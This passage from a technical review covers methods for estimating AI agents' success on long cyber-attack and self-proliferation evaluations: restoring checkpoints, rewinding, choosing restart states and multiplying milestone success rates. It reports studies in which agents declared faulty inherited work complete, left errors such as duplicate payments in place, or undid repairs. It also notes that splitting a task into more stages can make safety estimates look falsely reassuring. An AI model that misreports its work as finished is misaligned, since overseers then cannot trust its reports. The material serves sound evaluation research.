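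Duplicated effects are harder to catch. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes a bank transfer and is then restored to a point before it. The agent makes the transfer again, but the model writes a different reference number, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in the paper guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The paper also mentions a case in which single-use login tokens reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. In a cyber test, that could let the agent reuse a token. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) describes ACRFence's remedy as recording irreversible tool effects and checking that record on restoration.

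### When the agent can rewind by itself

AgentRewind gives the agent two extra tools. One lists earlier points in the run, and the other takes the agent back to the point it chooses. The system restores both the conversation and the working folder, and adds a note the agent wrote before going back about what it learned from the abandoned attempt.

Zhuang and colleagues tested rewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in order. When an agent submits its work, the program reports the first requirement the work fails. A run ends in failure after five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement. In one task, agents had to catalog image files, six of which the designers had deliberately damaged. Two agents, one with rewind and one without, ran the catalog program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. The agent without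 rewind couldn't recreate the originals and met 9 of the 10 requirements. The agent with rewind went back to just before the mistake and met all 10.

GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from where it was, 78.0% when it started again from the beginning with notes on the earlier failures, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. For a stricter comparison, the team took 50 failed runs, made two identical copies of each final state, and let the agent continue from one and rewind from the other. In both cases, the agent received a message about the repeated failure and was asked to try something different. It recovered in 4 of the 50 runs when it continued and in 15 when it could rewind.

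The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both groups depended on the program's messages about what was wrong. An agent attacking a real network gets no such messages. The team also set no limit on tokens or steps, so the agents that rewound may have used more of both.

The team also tried restoring only part of the state. When the system restored only the conversation, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for agents that never rewound. When it restored only the files, success was 65.9%. A bad restoration after a crash could plausibly do similar harm, because the model would be working from a description of files that no longer exist.

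Rewinding isn't outside help if the scaffold offers it in every run and the agent decides when to use it and how far to go back. The result still isn't comparable with results from a scaffold that has no rewind. In a test of misuse, rewinding should leave the victim's network unchanged, as a restart should. AgentRewind would do so if its working folder were on the attacker's machine, because it doesn't change other systems.

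Rewinding can count as human help in one run and not in another, depending on who asks for it. Guo and colleagues let the agent, the scaffold or the user rewind a run, so a person watching could spot a mistake and take the agent back before the agent notices it. Evaluators therefore need to log who asked for each rewind. They should also keep counting the tokens the agent used on abandoned attempts, even though the work is gone.

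## Which state to restart from

Even if evaluators can restore any state exactly, they still have to choose one. If an agent stalls after step 16 of TLO, they could build a clean network with the first 16 steps complete, keep the network as the agent left it, use one from a model that got further, or go back to the agent's first serious mistake. Whether the agent then succeeds may depend on which state they choose.

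| Starting state | Question it answers | How it can flatter the agent | How it can hold the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared by people | Could the agent do the next stage if the earlier ones had gone well? | It gives away information and spares the agent its own mess | The agent doesn't know how the state came about |
| Reached by the same model | How well does the model continue its own work? | Evaluators may pick the tidiest run | A few poor runs may stand for all of them |
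| Reached by another model | Can the agent take over someone else's work? | A stronger model may have left better work | The agent inherits mistakes it might not have made |
| Just after an error | Can the agent notice and repair damage? | Little depends on the error yet | The damage may be beyond repair |

### Prepared states

People who build a starting state know what the agent has to do next, and it is hard for them to keep that knowledge out of the state. For example, they might put the agent on a machine with one stolen password in its notes. An agent that had reached that point on its own might have twenty passwords, most of them useless, and a page of wrong guesses about the network. Choosing the right password is part of the next stage, so the builders have already done some of the agent's work.

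A prepared state can also leave out information the agent would have picked up in a real run. An agent that has broken into a machine knows how to get back in if the connection drops, and several steps earlier it may have come across a document naming the database server. If the builders leave that document out of the notes, the later stages become harder than they would have been in a real run.

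This matters most when a developer wants to use failures as evidence of safety. In a method that Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024, evaluators start an agent from a prepared state at each milestone and run it a few times. If it always fails, they want to conclude that it would rarely complete the real task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many failures this conclusion needs. The conclusion also depends on what they call a "transport assumption", which the test doesn't check. The assumption is that, whatever has happened earlier in a real run, the agent is never more likely to complete the next milestone than it is from the prepared state.

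Even if the assumption holds on average, the estimate can be wrong. To adapt an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, suppose an agent works out how the network is organized in one run out of ten. In those runs it completes both of two stages, and in the others it completes neither. Separate tests from prepared states would show a 10% success rate on each stage. Multiplying these gives 1% for the pair, but the true rate is 10%. Restarting from agent-reached states would avoid this mistake if the agent's notes or transcript preserved what it had worked out, because every run that reached the second stage had that insight.

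### States the same model reached

Agent-reached states contain the agent's own discoveries and mess, so they are the natural choice for estimating what it would do alone, but getting enough of them is difficult. In 2024, Højmark and colleagues tested restarts on ten tasks involving programming, logic and math, mostly with GPT-4o. They started each stage from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous stage and multiplied the success rates, as the next section explains. When they required the agent to reach every milestone in the right order, the result agreed with the end-to-end success rate on nine of the ten tasks, within its margin of error.

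On the tenth task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor work. Restarting from those seven states gave an estimated success rate of 0.1% for the whole task, while 1% of the end-to-end runs had succeeded. When the team started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Given the pass rate of about 7% at the first milestone, these estimates imply that the agent finished the rest of the task about 1% of the time when it started from its own work and more than half the time when it started from the human's.

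The end-to-end figure of 1% is uncertain because it comes from one success in 100 runs. The real rate could plausibly be as low as 0.03% or as high as 5%, so this case can't establish which estimate was closer. But it shows that changing the starting state alone can change an estimate about fortyfold.

Evaluators learn much less from a hundred restarts spread over seven states than from a hundred restarts from a hundred different states. Suppose that one successful first stage in ten leaves good work behind. A sample of seven states would then contain no good ones almost half the time, and repeating the restarts from those states wouldn't fix that. Picking the best-looking state would instead bias the results upward. It is safer to use every state that passed the milestone, or a random selection of them.

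### States another model left behind

If the model under test never reaches a stage, evaluators may have to borrow a state from a model that did. They can also use a borrowed state to start several models from the same point. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents cope with work that another agent has left behind. It used two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE, in which agents change a code repository, and Terminal-Bench, in which they work on a whole machine through its command line. Both check the agent's work with tests it can't see.

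Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3, first attempted the tasks, with up to eight hours per attempt. The team kept a final state only if the model had changed something, declared the work complete, and failed the hidden tests. Two human reviewers then checked that each attempt was a coherent effort at the task and that the tests matched the request. To rebuild a state, the team applied the saved changes to the original repository or replayed the recorded commands on a fresh machine, then confirmed that the result still failed. The process produced 198 states from 111 tasks. Many were nearly right, and the median DeepSWE state passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

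Five other models then attempted the same tasks from the clean original state and from the inherited states, with the same request, scaffold and budget. Nobody told them that an earlier attempt existed or gave them its transcript.

| Model | DeepSWE, clean start | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean start | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
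| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Every model did much worse from the inherited work than from a clean start, even though on DeepSWE most of the job was already done. The order of the models changed too. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 percentage points from a clean start but trailed it by 15.2 points from the inherited states. The Terminal-Bench results cover only 21 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

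Li and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call acceptance bias, in which agents treat the inherited work as the definition of what remains to be done and don't check it against the request. On DeepSWE, the agents could always discard the inherited work and start again, but none did. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. From a clean start, the same models passed 73% to 88% of those tests. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash read the inherited code, ran the tests that came with it, saw them pass and submitted the code unchanged. When it started from scratch, it had passed all 11 of the hidden tests that this submission failed. GPT-6-Sol accepted the inherited work less readily. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the team sampled, it identified the defect and tried to repair it.

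These drops are probably larger than evaluators would see when restarting a stalled attack. The team deliberately kept work that looked finished but was wrong, whereas a state saved at a milestone has at least passed that milestone's check. They also excluded attempts that ran out of time before the agent declared success, which may be the most common kind in a long cyber range. Every inherited state was both faulty and from a different model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of taking over another model's work from the effect of taking over bad work.

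Milestone checks still miss some errors. An agent may reach the right machine with a false belief about the network in its notes, and its successor may accept that belief as readily as these agents accepted the code. Giving the successor the full transcript may not help. Li and colleagues mention that results on an earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, showed that more context from a failed attempt can make the next agent do worse.

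### The state just after an error

A restart just after an error tests whether an agent can recover from it. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 4,568 attempts by ten open-weight models at tasks such as serving telecom customers and managing accounts in everyday apps. The researchers searched these attempts for actions that left something wrong, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and saved the environment and the conversation immediately after 129 such errors. The researchers did not plant any of the errors. Twelve models then continued from the saved states, usually with another model's history.

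The researchers tested each model on each state under four conditions, giving it progressively more information about the error. They counted a recovery as complete only if the agent corrected the error and finished the task without damaging protected data. In the customer-service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the error, follow the company's policy and meet the user's goal.

| What the agent learned | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: fully recovered |
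|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| An earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Which action it was | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| What it changed and, where known, how to undo it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best of the twelve models, although it attempted only 75 of the 129 states because the researchers didn't run it on the app tasks. Most of the other models gained almost nothing from learning that they had inherited a mistake, or even where it was.

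Some of the failures were unavoidable. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each error could be undone. They carried out a working fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't settle the other 57. GPT-6.1-sol attempted 37 of the states with a known fix, and fully recovered 54% of the time with a repair plan and 32% without one. Evaluators should make the same check before restarting from a damaged state. If an agent in a cyber range has locked the only account that gives access to the next machine, every restart from that state will fail, and the results won't measure the agent's skill at the next stage.

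The researchers also tested ten models on 18 states where their software repaired the damage and added the fix to the history before the agent continued. Task success was 44 points higher than with unaided continuation and about 11 points higher than when the models started those tasks from scratch, though the second difference could be chance. In these fairly short tasks, the damage seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the history of how it happened. Even so, the agents undid the fix at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

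An agent can pass a milestone without having recovered from its error. On the app tasks, 40 of the 84 continuations that completed the task left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In an attack simulation, an evaluator who looks only at the next milestone could miss an error that causes trouble two stages later.

Restarting immediately after an error catches it before much depends on it. In ordinary runs, people usually notice the error only later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible after a median gap of another 67% of the run. An evaluator who goes back to the last milestone before the visible failure would therefore often restart from a state that already contains the error.

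Going back further doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. These numbers are approximate because the AI model Claude traced the errors, with only one copy reading each run. In 37 of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison with human annotators, Claude placed the error before the step they had marked as decisive.

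### Whether earlier errors cause more errors

An early mistake can spoil later steps that rely on it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a wrong assumption or a faulty table stays in an agent's working files while the agent patches small things around it without rechecking the original. A mistake might also do harm just by being in the transcript. Language models learn to continue text the way it began, so a transcript full of errors might lead to more of them.

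*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated this second effect from the first. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to English words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the previous total was wrong.

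Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose. The largest models tested without step-by-step reasoning, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but also got worse with a faulty one. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, while asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve it. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

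Newer agents nearly always reason before they act, so this effect may have become less important. The evidence about them is less direct, because most of it comes from observing runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that after a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never solved the task, and in 38.5% the agent's reasoning never flagged the error. Language models made these judgments. The figures also can't show that the first mistake caused the failure, since a hard task makes both more likely.

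The SWE-Residual experiment is better evidence because its models attempted the same tasks with and without the faulty work. They used their highest reasoning settings and still did badly. Reasoning may keep a model from imitating a bad record but not from trusting faulty work.

The transcript is therefore part of the starting state in a restart and can bias the result by itself. If a prepared state includes a flawless invented history, a model without reasoning could be more accurate than it would be after a real run. A short briefing avoids inventing a history but also removes the failed attempts, which might have misled the agent or warned it what not to try again.

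### Comparing prepared and agent-reached states

Since no single state is free of bias, evaluators can restart from both kinds and see whether it matters.

1. Save the state each time an agent passes the milestone, in as many separate runs as the budget allows. Use all of these states or choose among them at random. If the model never passes the milestone, borrow states from another model and report the results separately.
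2. Build one prepared state, and list every password, file and note in it that the agent would otherwise have had to find.
3. Check that a person or a script can finish the next stage from each state, using a spare copy.
4. Run the agent from every state with the same budget for the stage. Divide the restarts evenly among the agent-reached states, and make about as many from the prepared state as from all of those together.
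5. Compare the success rates, and look at each agent-reached state separately before averaging.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 24 of 30 restarts (80%) from the prepared state and 9 of 30 (30%) from states it reached itself, with six restarts from each of five states. If the nine successes are spread evenly across the five states, then probably either something common to the agent's own work is holding it back or the prepared state gives it too much help. If six come from one state and three from another, the agent's results depend heavily on how its earlier stages went, and the 30% could change a lot with five new states. In that case, more runs up to the milestone would be more useful than further restarts from the same five states.

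If the gap is large, evaluators should report both rates, because an average would hide it. They can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as adding the agent's useless passwords and false leads to the prepared state, or removing them from a state the agent reached. The notes and the environment still have to match, since agents in the AgentRewind tests did worse when only one of the two was rolled back. If adding the useless passwords lowers the prepared rate from 80% to 35%, the agent can probably carry out the next stage but has trouble finding the right way in. A human accomplice could fix that in a minute, so the 80% is closer to the danger from a skilled misuser, and the 30% to the danger from an agent working alone.

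If the agent instead does better from its own states than from the prepared one, the evaluators should check whether it had learned something earlier in the run that the prepared state leaves out. Until they have ruled that out, failures from the prepared state are weak evidence that the agent can't complete the stage.

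## Estimating end-to-end success from restarts

Evaluators who have measured an agent's success rate at each stage can multiply the rates to get a composed estimate of how often it would complete the whole task. If an agent passes the first of two stages 10% of the time, and passes the second 20% of the time when it starts there, it should complete the task about 2% of the time. Evaluators can use this method to estimate the success rate of an attack they have never seen the agent complete, but the estimate can be several times too low or too high even when its margin of error looks small.

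### DeepMind's milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this calculation in a 2024 paper when testing for self-proliferation, which includes an agent's ability to set up its own infrastructure and acquire resources. The UK government's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* is a public version of ten of the tasks, including setting up an email account, installing a model and creating a Bitcoin wallet. Evaluators can run each task from end to end or one milestone at a time.

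The DeepMind team moved to a more elaborate method only when a simpler one produced no successes:

1. Run the whole task several times. If any runs succeed, use their success rate.
2. If none does, divide the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. Start the agent ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage.
3. Multiply the success rates of the stages.
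4. If all ten runs of a stage fail, have an expert choose among actions that the agent proposes, which the next section covers.

The Bitcoin task has three milestones: downloading the software, creating a wallet and generating an address. An agent could hardly do these in another order, so the task suits the method well. For three milestones, the calculation is

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

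where the vertical bar means "given that the agent has passed". The formula is exact under two conditions. Every successful run must pass all the milestones in order, and each rate must describe the agent in the states it would really reach. A prepared state may not meet the second condition, for the reasons in the previous section.

### A two-stage example

Suppose an agent passes each of two stages one time in 20, so it completes the whole task one time in 400, or 0.25% of the time. If evaluators do 100 end-to-end runs, there is a 78% chance that none will succeed, in which case they will estimate the success rate as zero. If one run succeeds, they will estimate 1%, which is four times too high. Only about five runs will reach the second stage, so the evaluators will learn little about it.

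Suppose they run each stage 100 times instead. They will almost certainly see at least one success at each stage. If the agent passes the first stage four times and the second six times, the composed estimate is 0.04 × 0.06, or 0.24%.

The usual measure of this kind of noise is the variance, the average squared distance between an estimate and its long-run average. For a success rate p measured in N independent runs, the variance is p(1 − p)/N (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*).

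- The end-to-end estimate has a variance of 0.0025 × 0.9975 / 100, or about 0.0000249.
- Each stage rate has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / 100, or 0.000475.
- When two independent estimates have the same mean m and variance v, their product has a variance of 2m²v + v². Here that is 2 × 0.0025 × 0.000475 + 0.000475², or about 0.0000026.

The composed estimate has about 9.6 times lower variance, so its typical error (the square root of the variance) falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

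The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of restarts, because they may use more resources. If a run ends as soon as it fails a stage, 100 end-to-end runs include 100 tries at the first stage and about five at the second, while the composed estimate takes 200 tries. With 200 tries, evaluators could do about 190 end-to-end runs, and the composed estimate's variance would then be only five times lower. The full advantage returns if failed runs continue until they have used the budget for both stages, as often happens in cyber ranges.

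The placement of the milestones also matters. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), a mathematical study of a related method, shows that the variance is lowest when the stages are about equally difficult. If the agent in the example passed the first stage half the time and the second stage once in 200 attempts, the whole task would be just as hard, but restarts would only halve the variance. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the second stage. Evaluators should then give most of their restarts to that stage or look for a milestone that divides it.

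### Multilevel splitting

Since the 1950s, researchers have estimated the probability of rare events this way, using a technique called multilevel splitting, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). To estimate how often a communications network will collapse, an engineer could define levels of increasing trouble and estimate the chance of getting from each level to the next, instead of simulating the network millions of times and counting the collapses.

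*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the levels are fixed in advance:

1. Start a set number of simulations, say 1,000, from the ordinary starting conditions.
2. Whenever one reaches the first level, save a checkpoint with everything the simulator needs to restart. Suppose 80 do.
3. Start 1,000 new simulations from those saved states, with fresh random events, and count how many reach the second level.
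4. Repeat until the last level, then multiply the fractions.

This is the milestone method with agent-reached states. The simulator must be able to stop and resume from its current state, and each continuation must have its own random events. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) calls these requirements restartability and independent continuation. An agent meets the second requirement only if its model chooses words with some randomness, since a model that always picked the most likely word would tend to repeat the same continuation.

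Under these conditions, the result is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true probability. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that splitting also needs nested events, meaning that anything that reaches the final level must have passed through all the earlier ones. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) notes that the starting states must also be a fair sample of the states that reach each level. A state that people built isn't a sample of the agent's work, so an estimate composed from prepared states isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

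When evaluators have only a few agent-reached states to restart from, the estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is higher than calculated above if some states are much better starting points than others.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compares the milestone method with subset simulation, a method related to splitting that engineers use to estimate how often structures fail. Subset simulation creates new starting points at each level by randomly changing existing ones. This works when a starting point is a list of numbers, such as wind speeds and loads. It is hard to see how to make a small random change to ten hours of an agent's work and still have a coherent run, so evaluators have to reuse the states they have.

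Adaptive versions of splitting set the levels during the simulation by ranking the runs and keeping the most advanced. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) proved in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that a broad family of these methods is unbiased whatever measure of progress is used to rank the runs. A poor measure makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average. Adaptive splitting could be useful for agents because nobody would need to know the right milestones beforehand, but it would require a finer score than nine milestones provide.

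*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive splitting to rare behavior in language models and reports that it produced fewer false estimates of zero than other methods did. The method works on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It doesn't restart an agent in a saved environment, so the result is only indirect evidence that adaptive splitting would work for long tasks.

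### The ten-task test

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method in 2024 on tasks easy enough that they could also measure the end-to-end success rate. They ran six tasks with GPT-4o and four easier ones with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both restarts and end-to-end runs, the agents had to submit an answer at each milestone and had at most 30 messages to complete a task. The team did 100 end-to-end runs of each task and 100 runs of each stage. A restarted agent started with the transcript of a successful earlier run and could use only as many messages as that run had left.

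The team then graded the end-to-end runs in two ways. Under the stricter grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under the other, it needed only the right final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Composed estimate | Upper limit of estimate | Every milestone right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
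| Debug a script | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci number | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
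| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under the stricter grading, the composed estimates agreed with the end-to-end rates on every task except the first, where the agents had only seven poor states to restart from. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten end-to-end rates were above the upper limit. The estimate for the scavenger hunt was about half the real rate.

The end-to-end rates have their own sampling error. A rate of 25% or 76% from 100 runs has a typical error of about four percentage points. The Moon and Collatz results exceed their limits by less than two points, which could easily be due to chance, but the scavenger hunt and the freon task exceed theirs by more than 25 points, which chance can't explain.

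The last two columns differ only because the team graded the same runs in two ways. In 33 of the 100 scavenger hunts, the agent missed a milestone, either by submitting a wrong answer there or by doing things in another order, but still reached the right final answer. The method estimated the strict success rate quite well, but an evaluator usually wants to know how often the agent reaches the final goal, since an attacker who copies a company's database harms the company whether or not he followed the expected steps.

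### Routes the milestones miss

Agents can succeed outside the planned sequence in several ways, such as by doing the steps in another order. In DeepMind's "Build product" task, for example, one milestone was to sign up for a recipe service and the next was to install web software, but an agent could install the software first.

An agent may also skip a milestone. One subtask in the ten-task test had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier subtask could still guess right one time in 12. Or the agent may take a route that nobody foresaw, as when a model worked through a math problem in marathons per hour instead of the kilometers per hour its designers expected. Sometimes the agent has done the step but the grader can't detect this, because the agent used the wrong format or forgot to submit its answer.

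Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each step depends on the last. In most real tasks, the steps depend less on each other. A programmer can fix the bugs in a large program in many orders, and an attacker who finds the database password on the first machine may not need the next twenty steps. The test is old and used models far weaker than current ones, but a stronger agent probably finds more shortcuts. The method also fits TLO better than a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route.

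Evaluators can correct for this by letting some runs continue after they miss a milestone. Suppose 40 of 100 runs pass the first milestone, and half of the restarts from there reach the goal. The composed estimate is 20%. If the other 60 runs continue to the end and 15 of them reach the goal by another route, the estimate rises by 15 percentage points to 35%. The correction works only if the other routes succeed often enough to show up in ordinary runs. If they succeed as rarely as the planned route, evaluators face the same problem that milestones were meant to solve. For tasks that don't divide neatly into milestones, Højmark and colleagues suggest looking to other methods for rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling.

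### Causes that two stages share

A composed estimate can be too low even if every successful run passes the milestones in order. The previous section gave an extreme case, in which one insight decided both stages, but a weaker shared cause has the same effect. Suppose an agent begins half its runs with a good plan and half with a poor one. It passes each of two stages 80% of the time with the good plan, but only 10% of the time with the poor one. Averaged over both plans, it passes each stage 45% of the time. Evaluators who test the stages separately, each time with a fresh agent, will multiply 0.45 by 0.45 and estimate about 20%.

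But the agent succeeds in 64% of the runs with the good plan (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of the runs with the poor one (0.1 × 0.1), for an average of 32.5%. The estimate is too low because 40 of every 45 runs that pass the first stage have the good plan. Runs that reach the second stage therefore pass it about 72% of the time, and 0.45 × 0.72 gives about 32.5%.

Restarts from agent-reached states measure the 72% if those states preserve the plan, whereas restarts from a prepared state measure the 45%.

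Dependence can also make the product too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is one quarter, but the true rate could be anything from zero, if the steps never succeed together, to one half, if they always do. The true rate falls below the product when success at one step makes success at the next less likely, for instance when an agent gets through the first stage with a brute-force search that leaves it few tokens for the second. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were related in runs by four models with budgets of up to 50 steps, so evaluators shouldn't assume independence without checking it.

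Multiplying stage success rates can also give the wrong overall rate if evaluators first average each stage's rate over several tasks. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages 90% of the time on an easy task and 10% of the time on a hard one. The average rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives an overall success rate of 25%. The agent actually completes 81% of the easy runs and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, therefore advise multiplying the rates within each task before averaging over tasks.

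### Estimates that are too high

The errors in the ten-task test mostly made agents look weaker than they were. In software work where each step builds on the last, clean starting states seem to make agents look stronger than they are. Peng and colleagues cite two examples. In ChainSWE, which gives agents a series of bugs in the same program, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from a clean state, but at most 38% when they worked through the milestones continuously.

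These figures show that stage rates measured from clean states can be far above the rates in a continuous run. They don't show how wrong a composed estimate would have been, because neither benchmark multiplies its stage rates, but multiplying the rates would compound these errors. If an agent really passes each of nine stages 85% of the time, it completes 23% of its runs. If the tests overstate every stage rate by five points, the composed estimate is 39%.

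Budgets can introduce a similar error. If evaluators allow 100 million tokens for a whole run and then the same amount for each of nine stages, they are testing an agent with nine times the budget. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by carrying over the number of messages left. Evaluators who use prepared states have no earlier run with a remaining budget to carry over, so they have to divide the total themselves, and an equal division may leave too little for the hardest stage.

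Peng and colleagues propose a single check for all these problems. Evaluators calculate the composed estimate before any end-to-end runs, then compare it with the observed success rate. They call the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the observed rate the "horizon residual". In their example, an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, so the composed estimate is 41%, but the agent completes only 10% of the full runs. The residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A residual near zero would mean the estimate was about right, and a negative one would mean the agent did better than predicted.

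The residual doesn't identify the cause, which could be a cluttered transcript, damage from earlier steps or an overgenerous starting state. Computing it also requires some end-to-end successes, but a composed estimate is most useful when there are none. Evaluators could instead run the check on an easier version of the task, or with a stronger model that sometimes finishes, to see whether their estimates tend to be too high or too low. The error may differ for the harder task or the weaker model.

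More restarts reduce the random error in each stage rate but don't remove bias, so a large experiment can produce a precise but wrong estimate. Milletarì and Kundu make a related point that repeating a benchmark's tasks, however many times, can't correct for a selection of tasks that doesn't represent the work of interest. A precise composed estimate for TLO describes one simulated company network, and real networks differ.

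### When every restart fails

A stage with no successes makes the composed estimate zero, but a few failures don't show that the stage is impossible. An agent that passes a stage one time in four will fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

The DeepMind team handled this with a Bayesian calculation. For each stage, the researchers first treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updated that assumption with the results. After ten failures, the average estimate is 1 in 12, and the product for four such stages is about 1 in 20,700. Since the true rates could be higher, the team reported the upper end of the plausible range. On the task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues put the upper end below 1 in 2,700.

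The starting assumption contributes a lot to such a low number. If a task has four independent stages and every success rate is assumed to be equally likely at each, the average estimate for the whole task is 1 in 16 before anyone has run the agent. With eight stages it is 1 in 256. A developer can therefore get a lower, more reassuring starting estimate for the same agent and task by dividing the task into more stages.

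### What a failure erases

The DeepMind figure is for one attempt at the whole task, but an attacker can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a preprint from October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts a record of only failures can cover. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If defenders notice each failed step, remove the agent and change the passwords, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between.

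The researchers applied their method to the record of ten failures at each of four milestones to find how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so a run that passes two milestones and fails at the third uses three attempts.

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| All progress | 185 |
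| Only the attempt itself | 10 |

The calculation starts from the highest success rates compatible with the record. An agent that passed every milestone 8.8% of the time would fail 40 times in a row about one time in 40, since 0.912⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025. At a confidence level of 97.5%, evaluators accept a one-in-40 chance of certifying an agent that is too dangerous, so they can't rule out rates of 8.8%.

When the agent keeps its progress, it completes the task if at least four of its attempts succeed. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the agent's chance of completing the task is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the record covers ten attempts.

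When every failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. The chance that any given four consecutive attempts all succeed is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a streak could end at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the chance of getting one is at most 166 times that, or just under 1%. This sum slightly overstates the chance, and a computer-assisted proof shows that it stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts. If we instead count complete trials, each lasting until the first failure or the end of the task, the limit is 166 trials.

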